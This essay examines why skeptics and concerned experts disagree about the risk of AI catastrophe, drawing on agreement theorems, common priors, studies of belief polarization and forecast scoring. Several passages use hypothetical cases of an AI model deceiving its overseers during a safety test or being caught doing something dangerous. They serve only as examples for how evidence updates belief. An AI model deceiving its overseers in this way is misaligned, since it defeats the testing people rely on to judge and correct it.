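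The proof is short. If it is common knowledge that Anna's probability is 70%, there is a set of possible situations, including the real one, where she would always say 70%, so her average probability over that set is 70%. If it is also common knowledge that Ben's probability is 40%, his average over the same set is 40%. But if Anna and Ben have the same prior, they must give the event the same probability across the whole set, so their averages can't differ.

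The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), write that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. So if a well-informed person disagrees with you, they have probably seen something you haven't.

Two people can know each other's probability for an event and still rationally disagree. Aumann describes a case with four equally likely situations in which one person says one half and the other says one third. Each knows the other's estimate, but they can go on disagreeing because the person who says one third can't be sure that the other knows this.

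Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that if two people have a common prior and there are finitely many things each might have learned, they will agree after a finite number of turns stating their probabilities and revising them. There is no fixed limit on how many times they may repeat the same conflicting numbers before they suddenly agree. Repetition can be informative. If Anna says three quarters and Ben still says one quarter, she learns that he hasn't seen any of the things that would have made him certain.

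A later paper, *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), showed that almost any finite exchange of probabilities could come from two perfectly rational people. The only exception is an exchange in which one person claims complete certainty and the other doesn't agree at once. So the transcript of a failed argument can't prove that anyone was irrational, and in principle the skeptics and concerned experts of 2023 might have agreed after a few more turns. But this is a poor explanation of what happened. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis point out that long deadlocks are rare, and that one exchange is almost always enough to bring people to the answer they would have reached by pooling all their information. The participants in 2023 also gave each other their reasons, which should have led to agreement faster than exchanging probabilities alone.

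If the two sides knew each other's estimates and had shared most of what they knew, Aumann's theorem suggests that they lacked a common prior or that one of its other assumptions failed. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four such assumptions in the proof, more than Aumann's short statement reveals. One is common knowledge that both people update by the standard rule. This fails if a concerned researcher suspects that superforecasters dismiss anything without a historical precedent, or if a superforecaster thinks the researcher is caught up in a movement. Either can then treat the other's number as a sign of poor reasoning, when it might summarize real knowledge. The theorem also assumes that people trust what they are told, which rivals often don't.

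### When people read a test result differently

The common prior in Aumann's theorem includes both the chance of catastrophe and the probability of every possible piece of evidence in every possible world, so people who share it also agree on every likelihood ratio. In practice, much of the disagreement between skeptics and concerned people is about likelihood ratios.

Suppose an AI model deceives its overseers during a safety test. The concerned person thinks such a failure is three times as likely in a dangerous world, meaning one headed for an AI catastrophe, as in a safe one. Her odds go from 1:3 to 3:3, and her probability rises from 25% to 50%. The skeptic thinks that testers who work hard to provoke deception will find some in either kind of world. For him the likelihood ratio is 1, and his estimate stays at 0.1%. The ratio of their odds has tripled to 999, even though they accept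 the same account of the test and both follow Bayes' rule. (Someone who thought the failure was likelier in a safe world would even become less worried.)

How the skeptic interprets a single failed test hardly affects his estimate, since a likelihood ratio of 3 would only raise it from 0.1% to 0.3%. His interpretation matters much more as results accumulate. Ten independent failures with a ratio of 3 would raise his estimate to 98%, while any number with a ratio of 1 would leave it at 0.1%.

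When people assign different likelihood ratios to the same evidence, it is hard to say who is right. A doctor can find out how often a medical test comes back positive in people with and without a disease, because there are many patients of both kinds. Nobody has a sample of worlds that AI destroyed and worlds that it didn't, so the likelihood ratio depends on much the same kind of judgment as the prior.

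People may not learn how to read the evidence, however much of it they see. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that this can happen even when people start out almost certain about how to read it and almost agree.

In a version of their main example, with numbers added, Anna and Ben want to know whether the world is in state A or state B. They watch an endless series of signals, each either "a" or "b". Anna is almost sure that "a" will make up 70% of the signals in state A and 30% in state B, give or take half a percentage point. Ben is almost sure that the figures are 72% and 28%, with the same margin. Both also allow a tiny chance that the signals have nothing to do with the state.

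In the long run, 70% of the signals are "a", and Anna concludes that the world is in state A. Ben expected 72% or 28%, and after enough signals, chance can't explain the difference. He is left with a possibility he had thought very unlikely, that the signals mean nothing, so he returns to his prior. If the figure had been 72%, Ben would have been convinced and Anna would have returned to her prior. If their priors for A were one third and two thirds, they will end up at least about 33 percentage points apart whatever the signals show. Each could have predicted this, because each was nearly certain that they would learn the truth and the other wouldn't.

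This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, because Anna and Ben agree completely that about 70% of future signals will be "a". They disagree about what the signals mean, which is usually what people care about. If a skeptic with a prior of 0.1% decides that the record is noise and a concerned person with a prior of 25% decides that it proves danger, they end up almost 100 percentage points apart. If the concerned person instead decides that it proves safety, they end up 0.1 points apart.

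Acemoglu and colleagues proved that for any standard model of learning, some tiny uncertainty destroys long-run agreement, but not that every uncertainty does. Agreement can survive if the probabilities people assign to surprising signal frequencies tail off quickly enough, as they do in a bell curve. Even where agreement eventually breaks down, people's beliefs may be close for a long time first. But the uncertainty in the AI debate is larger than the tiny uncertainties in the model, since people disagree about whether a failed test is evidence of anything at all. I would take the result mainly as a warning against expecting more of the same data to end the disagreement.

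Acemoglu and colleagues also explain why more evidence can make each piece less convincing. Inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country may take it as proof of a secret weapons program. If they find residue everywhere they look, they will start to suspect their instruments. Similarly, if a test found deception in every AI model, a skeptic could reasonably wonder whether it would find deception in any system. Running the test on a system that both sides consider harmless would help, because they would learn something about the likelihood ratio.

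### Can reasonable people have different priors?

The skeptic's 0.1% and the concerned person's 25% are priors only in the everyday sense, since both people had read and thought about AI before arriving at them. The prior in the agreement theorems is what someone would believe with no information. If rational people must share that prior, all their disagreements come from different information or from mistakes, and enough honest discussion should remove them. But if rational people can have different priors, two of them could disagree indefinitely without either making a mistake.

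Aumann credits the economist John Harsanyi with the view that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann noticed that his own theorem could count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He didn't think this was conclusive, since people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic biases.

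Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have different tastes but not different prior probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, makes the more basic objection that if a model describes only what people now believe about the world and each other, the earlier stage at which they supposedly held a prior has no meaning, and neither does the claim that they shared one. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, try to give the common prior assumption a meaning that doesn't need such a stage.

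The most direct argument that priors should be the same comes from Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*. Every prior came from somewhere, and some origins should bother us. If you learned that you were convinced fleas could sing because an experimenter had altered your brain, you would have good reason to drop the belief. Hanson asks you to imagine a time before you knew which prior you would get. At that point you would have a "pre-prior", a set of probabilities covering both the facts and who ends up with which prior. His condition, which he calls pre-rationality, is that your actual prior should match what you get by updating the pre-prior on the news of who got what. For two people, with q as the first person's pre-prior and p₁ and p₂ as the two priors, this means that for any event E:

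q(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

The other person's prior, p₂, doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Once you know your own prior, learning theirs gives you no more information about the world. So if your priors differ, you have to believe that yours came from a process that tracks the truth and theirs didn't, except insofar as it resembles yours. Hanson's example is two astronomers with the same data who disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Neither can attribute their disagreement to inherited temperament, because genes for optimism are no more common among people in infinite universes. In his later essay *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson sums up what each would have to believe as "my prior had special origins".

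By Hanson's argument, if a concerned researcher thinks she is worried partly because she is an anxious person, or because of the friends she made at university, she can't also think that these things made her prior more accurate than a skeptic's. The skeptic can't think that his cheerful temperament made his prior more accurate either. Either of them can escape this conclusion by claiming that their beliefs had better origins, as people in this debate often do. The commenter who said that AI safety researchers are tempted to believe in their own importance made such a claim. Hanson's argument doesn't require anyone to ignore expertise, because years of work with AI systems count as information, not as part of the prior.

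One weak point in Hanson's argument is the imaginary time before anyone had a prior. Hanson accepts that beliefs at that time are counterfactual, and a reader who shares Gul's doubts about the ordinary prior stage will probably doubt an even earlier one too. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, finds the argument interesting but "not clearly right". It contrasts Hanson with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that discovering a bias in the process that produced your prior doesn't oblige you to give the prior up. On this view, all justification has to stop somewhere, and no one's starting point came from an unbroken chain of unbiased steps. That seems right, but a skeptic who puts the risk at one in a billion can defend their prior in the same way, so it can't help either side persuade the other.

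Someone who accepts Hanson's argument still has to work out what the common prior should be. Suppose the skeptic and the concerned person decide that their difference is an accident of temperament and agree to compromise. If they average their probabilities, they get about 13%. If they take the geometric mean of their odds, which is at least as natural when the disagreement is about orders of magnitude, they get about 1.8%. Hanson's condition doesn't determine which method they should use.

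## Can the same evidence push people further apart?

Belief polarization occurs when two people move further apart after seeing the same evidence. This can happen even when both interpret alarming evidence the same way and become more worried, because the gap between their estimates can still grow in percentage points. It is more troubling when they move in opposite directions, so that the same news alarms the concerned person and reassures the skeptic. If people commonly reacted this way, publishing more test results and accident reports could deepen the disagreement about AI.

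### The capital punishment experiment

The best-known evidence that people react this way comes from Stanford University in the 1970s. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, suspected that people with strong opinions accept evidence they like at face value and look for flaws in evidence they don't. If so, even balanced findings could leave each side more convinced.

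The researchers surveyed 151 undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half of them in favor and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other suggesting that it doesn't. One study compared states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion. For each study, the students first saw only the result, then a description of the methods along with criticisms. At each stage they rated how much their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8.

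An appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) gives the original results in full. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that agreed with them 3.2 points more convincing than the one that didn't, and opponents favored theirs by 2.2 points. By the end, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favorable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favorable.

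Accounts of the experiment often leave out the results of its first stage. After seeing only the result in favor of deterrence, both groups reported moving toward the death penalty, by 1.3 and 0.4 points. After seeing only the opposite result, both reported moving away from it, by 0.7 and 0.9 points. Each group consistently reported moving toward its own side only after reading about the methods and criticisms, which gave students material to use against the study they disliked. An AI company's safety report, with its long account of methods and caveats, gives readers plenty of similar material.

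### Do people really move apart?

The first of the experiment's two weaknesses is that the students judged for themselves how much their views had changed. A committed supporter may report a change to show how strongly they feel, even if their view hasn't moved. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization on capital punishment when they asked people to report their own change. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's measured views before and after has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), however, concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that genuine polarization is "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence. Both statements can be true, since a few people may become more extreme without moving their group's average much.

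The other weakness is that every student read the same mixture of evidence, so there was nobody to compare them with. Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online with 118 people and got much the same result as in 1979. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favor of the death penalty and opponents 3.1 points against it. But these 118 people were part of a larger experiment, in which 686 people read randomly chosen pairs of studies. Some read two studies that supported deterrence, some two that contradicted it, and others inconclusive studies or a mixture.

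When Guess and Coppock compared these groups, the polarization disappeared. On a seven-point scale, people who read two studies in favor of deterrence believed in it about one point more than people who read two studies against it, and this difference was almost the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty. In both camps, people who read one study on each side believed in deterrence slightly more, by about 0.3 points, than people who read two inconclusive studies. If mixed evidence drove people apart, it should have made opponents believe in deterrence less. Support for the death penalty changed less than belief in deterrence, especially among opponents, perhaps because people can object to executions whether or not they deter anyone.

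Guess and Coppock ran two more experiments on other subjects. In one, they surveyed 2,122 Americans about gun control shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. Most of the effects were tiny, but evidence against gun control lowered support for it by about 7 percentage points among the people who had favored it. In the other, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Compared with people who saw one video from each side, opponents of a higher minimum wage who saw two videos in favor wanted it to be about $0.60 higher. Supporters who saw two videos against wanted it to be $1.70 lower. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates went in the direction of the information. (The participant numbers here include the corrections in a later *Errata*.)

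A minority could have reacted the other way without showing up in these averages. In the minimum wage experiment, one combination of opposing videos left people's preferred minimum wages more spread out than a neutral video did. Some people may have hardened their original views, or some may only have moved further than others in the same direction. Guess and Coppock also warn that people may respond differently in a heated argument than to a dry summary of research.

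Other large studies have found equally little backlash. Wood and Porter (2018), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and no correction made people believe the false claim more strongly. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, drew on 20 survey experiments and found that political information moved people slightly in the direction it supported, by similar amounts across groups, and that the effects lasted. He later wrote a book on the subject, *Persuasion in Parallel*. If two camps both move a little in the same direction, the distance between them hardly changes, and an observer could easily mistake this for a refusal to listen.

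### Motives and prior beliefs

People judge evidence unevenly, even if their views seldom move in opposite directions. Both the students in the 1979 experiment and Guess and Coppock's participants gave higher ratings to studies they agreed with. Many psychologists attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which people reason toward the conclusion they want. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people often do this to protect their place in a group. Someone whose friends all reject a scientific finding may lose more by accepting it than by wrongly rejecting it.

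In Kahan's best-known experiment, he and his colleagues gave Americans a small table of numbers and asked what it showed. People who were good with numbers read the table better than others did when it was about a skin cream. When the same numbers were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, the people who were good with numbers disagreed more along political lines than the others did, seemingly because they did the harder calculation mainly when the obvious answer was unwelcome. This is discouraging for the AI debate, in which nearly everyone is good with numbers. But the experiment tested how people read a table, and didn't show that their views on gun control moved apart.

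Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have criticized this kind of experiment because people's politics are closely tied to what they already believe about the facts. A conservative who doubts that a handgun ban reduced crime may be protecting his identity, or he may find the result surprising given what else he has read. An experiment that only varies whether a result suits someone's politics can't separate these explanations.

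Doubting a study because its result is surprising can be rational. Suppose a believer puts the chance that the death penalty deters murder at 80%, and a doubter puts it at 20%. Both think a study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study gives the right answer 90% of the time, while a worthless one is no better than a coin toss. After they read one study on each side, the believer should think there is a 55% chance that the study supporting deterrence is sound and a 26% chance that the opposing study is. For the doubter, these figures are reversed. They now disagree about which study is better, but neither has any reason to change their mind about deterrence, because the two results cancel out.

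The mistake would be to assume the unwelcome study is flawed, dismiss it, and then count the welcome one in full. A believer who did this would go from 80% to 90%, and would keep getting more confident however balanced the evidence was. A skeptic about AI risk who finds fault with every alarming test may be making this mistake, and so may a concerned person who does the same with every reassuring test. Their low opinion of the tests isn't enough to show this, because only a change in their estimates could.

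### How reasonable people can move in opposite directions

Maya and Tom both think there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. They then learn that a company caught a model doing something dangerous during testing. Maya thinks the outcome depends mainly on whether developers can find such problems, and she takes the catch as a sign that testing works. She considers a catch half as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, so her likelihood ratio is 0.5. Tom thinks tests find only a small share of the problems, so he takes the catch as a sign that many more have gone unnoticed, and his likelihood ratio is 2.

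Both start with odds of 1:9. Maya's odds fall to 0.5:9, a probability of 5.3%, and Tom's rise to 2:9, a probability of 18.2%. They have gone from agreement to a gap of 13 percentage points because of one report that neither disputes.

The table gives one set of beliefs that would produce these ratios, and what each person should have concluded if the company had tested the model and found nothing.

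| | Chance of a catch in a dangerous world | Chance of a catch in a safe world | Risk estimate after a catch | Risk estimate after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 30% | 60% | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| Tom | 60% | 30% | 18.2% | 6.0% |

A clean test would have worried Maya and reassured Tom, as it must if they are following Bayes' rule. Before the test, Maya thinks a catch has a 57% chance, and the average of her two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, is 10%, the same as her current estimate. Someone who would become more worried after a catch, and also more worried after a clean test because the model must be hiding something, is breaking the rule. So is a skeptic who would find both results reassuring. The easiest way to check whether people are breaking the rule is to ask them before the test what each result would mean to them.

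*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) works out when this kind of divergence is possible. It uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how unknowns and observations depend on each other. If the chance of catastrophe were the only unknown that affected the test result, and Maya and Tom agreed on how it did so, their beliefs would have to move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move apart because the result also depends on how good the testing is, which they disagree about. With other networks, two people who start on opposite sides should both become less sure of their views.

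Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, apply similar reasoning to the capital punishment experiment. They argue that people can polarize even when they read the evidence without bias, so the students' answers don't prove bias even if taken at face value. The logic seems right, but it requires supporters and opponents to have differed in some further belief that changed what the studies meant, as Maya and Tom do. A preference for one research method wouldn't be enough, because the researchers paired each method with each conclusion.

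The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks explanations like these miss an important feature of polarization: people can often predict it. A student choosing between a job at an AI safety charity and one at a software company may be fairly sure that the charity would make her more worried about AI and the software company less. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst points out that this is incompatible with the standard Bayesian theory. If she expects to be more worried after a year of learning and thinking clearly, she should be more worried already. Maya and Tom obey this rule, since neither could have predicted before the test which way their estimate would move on average.

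In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that the standard theory is too strict, because predictable polarization can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious how a rational person should respond to it. Someone who looks for a flaw in an argument and finds one has learned something clear. If they find nothing, they can't tell whether the argument is good or they missed the flaw. So a person who searches the other side's arguments harder will find more flaws there, and may drift toward their own side even though each search made them better informed. Many people read about AI risk in roughly this way. It is less clear that they are being rational, since they know they are searching one side harder and could correct for it.

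### Has this happened with AI risk?

Nobody appears to have repeated the capital punishment experiment with AI risk. That would mean giving committed skeptics and concerned people the same mixed evidence and comparing them with similar people who didn't see it. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, the two sides' medians moved slightly closer together.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and randomly gave them one of four texts. Three warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which predicts very rapid progress in AI. The fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and reactions were similar across the four texts. Only 87 experts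 got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so even a moderate effect would have been hard to detect. Some objected strongly to what they read, including one who complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which could be biased assimilation or a fair criticism.

The Harvard talk by Nate Soares comes closest to a case of the same arguments moving people apart. Kestin and Soares found that newcomers became more worried and self-described experts didn't, which created a gap between less-informed and better-informed people. But the audience didn't divide by prior opinion, since people's initial estimates didn't significantly predict who would change.

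Experiments with the general public suggest that warnings about AI can change people's views, at least for a short time. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a group of 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI, and a single reading substantially changed their views. Some critics fear that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI does today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK, and found that participants remained just as concerned about present harm. Neither study gave people evidence on both sides, so the results provide little evidence about whether a balanced report would drive skeptics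 and concerned people apart.

The other recent evidence is about subjects other than AI risk. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Americans discuss a political issue with a chatbot that claimed to belong to one of the two main parties. When the chatbot disagreed with them, they neither moderated nor hardened their positions, whichever party it claimed. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and found that facts and reasoned rebuttals accounted for most of the effect. Even people who distrusted AI, or whose friends shared their beliefs, changed their minds a good deal. But conspiracy theories often include claims that people can check today, which forecasts of catastrophe mostly lack.

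So in practice, fear of a backlash is a poor reason to withhold evidence about AI risk. Maya and Tom's kind of disagreement is harder to rule out, because an experiment would detect it only if it grouped people by their beliefs about testing. The forecasters who drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos came close to this kind of disagreement. But they were explaining forecasts about regulation, and they may have interpreted the news to fit the numbers they already had.

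## How can anyone check a forecast of catastrophe?

Forecasters who interpret the news to fit their old numbers usually end up with a worse record once it's clear whether the events they forecast happened. The first thing to check about a weather forecaster is calibration, which means that it rains on about 10% of the days when they gave a 10% chance of rain. But someone who knows that it rains on a tenth of all days could say 10% every morning and be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell wet days from dry ones.

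Scoring rules measure both qualities at once. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score gives a much larger penalty for extremely confident errors, and the penalty is infinite if someone calls an event impossible and it happens. Under both rules, people get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. Luck has a large effect on any single score, so researchers average over many questions.

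An existential catastrophe from AI would happen at most once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If humanity is still here in 2100, someone who gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by then will get a Brier score of 0.04, where zero is perfect, and someone who said 0.12% will get almost exactly zero. Both will have scored very well, but the scores won't show whose estimate was closer to the true risk, because an event with a 20% chance doesn't happen four times out of five.

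### What ten quiet years would show

Waiting for a few years helps surprisingly little. Take the final medians from the 2023 collaboration, a 20% risk by 2100 for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics. If a concerned person spreads her 20% evenly over the years from 2026, just under 3 percentage points fall in the first ten. She therefore thinks there is about a 97% chance that those years will pass without a catastrophe. For the skeptic, the chance is about 99.98%. Ten quiet years would favor the skeptic's view by this likelihood ratio:

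0.9998 / 0.973 ≈ 1.03

An onlooker who began by thinking the two views equally likely would be about 51% confident in the skeptic's view by the end of the decade. Even if humanity reached 2100 safely, the ratio would be only 1.25 and the onlooker's confidence about 56%. If the same yearly risk continued beyond 2100, it would take roughly 770 years without a catastrophe to reach a ratio of ten.

Years without a catastrophe are stronger evidence if the concerned person expects the danger to come early, as many do. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. The table shows how the ratio depends on the risk that the concerned person assigns to the first decade.

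| Concerned person's risk for the first ten years | Chance of ten quiet years on that view | Ratio in favor of the skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (20% by 2100, spread evenly) | 97.3% | 1.03 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.11 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 95% | 5% | 20 |

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade belongs near the second row, so ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against it. That evidence would be even weaker if nobody had built the kind of AI he worries about by then.

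Years without a catastrophe can also make a forecaster look more skilled than they are. In 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, asked 34 people how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored their answers 25 years later. Experts on the spread of nuclear weapons had given an average of 5% for the first 10 years and 11% for the full 25, while the others had given 13% and 18%. No nuclear war happened, so the experts scored better. But Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the others with the same forecasts. Going by the averages, the outcome favors the experts' view only slightly, because they thought 25 years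 without nuclear war was only about 1.09 times as likely as the others did (89% compared with 82%).

### Are the probabilities fit to guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should disregard these probabilities. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a track record, and in their view forecasters of AI catastrophe have none of these.

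Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of other species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these tells us whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that such a count would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but only from current technology, which isn't what people are worried about.

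A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global disaster. We have no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it.

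Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know an event's true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, that forecaster is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Showing that the other forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and around a trillion with the Brier score.

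These enormous numbers come from averaging over every kind of event. A test confined to rare events would need far fewer forecasts. If a forecaster gave 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none of them happened, there would be good reason to suspect exaggeration, because a well-calibrated forecaster would have only about a 5% chance of such a run. But the 300 events would have to be about something other than AI catastrophe, and it isn't clear that a forecaster who exaggerates the risk of volcanic eruptions, for example, would also exaggerate the risk from AI.

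Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also raise the estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%, which is half the higher figure but about 50 times the lower one. Tetlock and colleagues, by contrast, recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes because it makes forecasters afraid of missing one. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof.

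That is an argument about political legitimacy, and it has some force. A government that bans the open release of AI models should be able to explain why to the people who lose by it, and a panel's estimate of 3% is a weak explanation. But Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible, and a reader who commented on the essay asked why, given the uncertainty, policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. The essay also claims that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast that nobody can check.

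A government has to judge the risk when it decides on a safety rule, even if it never states a number. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that the government values at a $100 trillion loss. The rule is worth its cost if the risk without it is above 0.02%. A government that rejects the rule is acting as if the risk were lower than that, unless it doubts that the rule would work or has some other objection.

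Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that calling a risk "negligible" implies a probability without stating it. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), she imagines someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million but would raise that to one in a thousand if AI helped someone shut down the US power grid for a day, which they think has a 1% chance of happening. These numbers contradict each other, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the person's estimate. Hickman doesn't mention this contradiction, but it strengthens her case, because nobody could have found it if the person had only said "negligible". Checks like this can reveal inconsistent beliefs, but they can't settle the main dispute.

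### Asking about evidence instead of odds

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, suggests asking experts for more than a probability. Lohn uses two measures from an established mathematical theory of evidence. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and "Plausibility" is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

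He illustrates them with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know of only one star. Its Plausibility is 4/6, because as many as four sides could have stars. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, going by the sides you have seen. The gap between Belief and Plausibility shows how much you don't know, which you can't tell from 1/3 alone.

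Lohn shows that skeptics and concerned people could, in principle, have the same Belief in catastrophe even if their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. Suppose both groups give a weight of 0.05% to the evidence for catastrophe. The skeptics give 49.95% to the evidence against it and leave 50% for what they don't know, while the concerned give 0.15% to the evidence against it and leave 99.8% for what they don't know. Lohn calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the weight of the evidence for it by the total weight of the evidence for and against it. This gives 0.1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned, although they disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. He doubts that this describes the real groups, because their stated reasons suggest that they also differ in Belief.

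Combining several experts' answers is harder. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and say they know nothing else, their combined Belief is 32%. If they treat the remaining 85% and 80% as certainty that there will be no catastrophe, their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges this problem, and also that people have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities. No future event could show that a Belief of 0.05% was wrong, either. Still, policymakers would learn something by asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for and against catastrophe separately.

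### How well do people forecast decades ahead?

Most old forecasts are little help in judging long-range accuracy. Open Philanthropy notes that many were too vague to score, and that the data needed to check others no longer exists or can't be trusted. Tetlock's 1988 and 1997 surveys are rare exceptions. He asked people how likely it was that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked about changes to national borders.

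Experts on nuclear weapons had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other participants (lower is better). When the experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't simply raising the alarm about every country. On borders, experts did no better than anyone else. Accuracy declined with time on both subjects, but the error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders. Expertise that helps over five years can therefore still help over 25, at least on some subjects.

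This gives some support to Hickman's view that people who have been right about recent AI progress deserve more trust about its long-run dangers. But it doesn't yet favor either side, since neither group in the 2022 tournament has a clearly better short-run record. AI catastrophe is also much harder to forecast than the subjects Tetlock and colleagues studied. They chose slow-moving developments to give forecasters a fair chance, and experts could study how other countries had acquired nuclear weapons.

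Their answer scale is another limitation. Participants answered in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. About 65% of all answers were zero. A skeptic at 0.12% and a concerned person at 4% would both have answered zero, so the results can't show whether anyone can tell such small risks apart.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

The substitute test in the 2022 tournament was a form of reciprocal scoring. In the basic version, organizers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If you expect the other group to search hard for the truth, your best strategy is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because each expects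 the others to choose it.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on 1,284 people and ten questions that would soon have answers, such as the price of oil at the end of the month. They offered some participants prizes for accuracy and others prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, while the rest had an equal chance of a prize whatever they forecast. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which also accounted for how uncertain people were, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

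The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what happened, so matching them meant getting close to the truth. A panel asked about extinction has no such link to outcomes. The method's second test was closer to this situation. In August 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted how various policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19, and ranked the policies in much the same order. Their agreement about policies did not guarantee an accurate forecast of the death toll. Their pooled forecast for total deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, and the real figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

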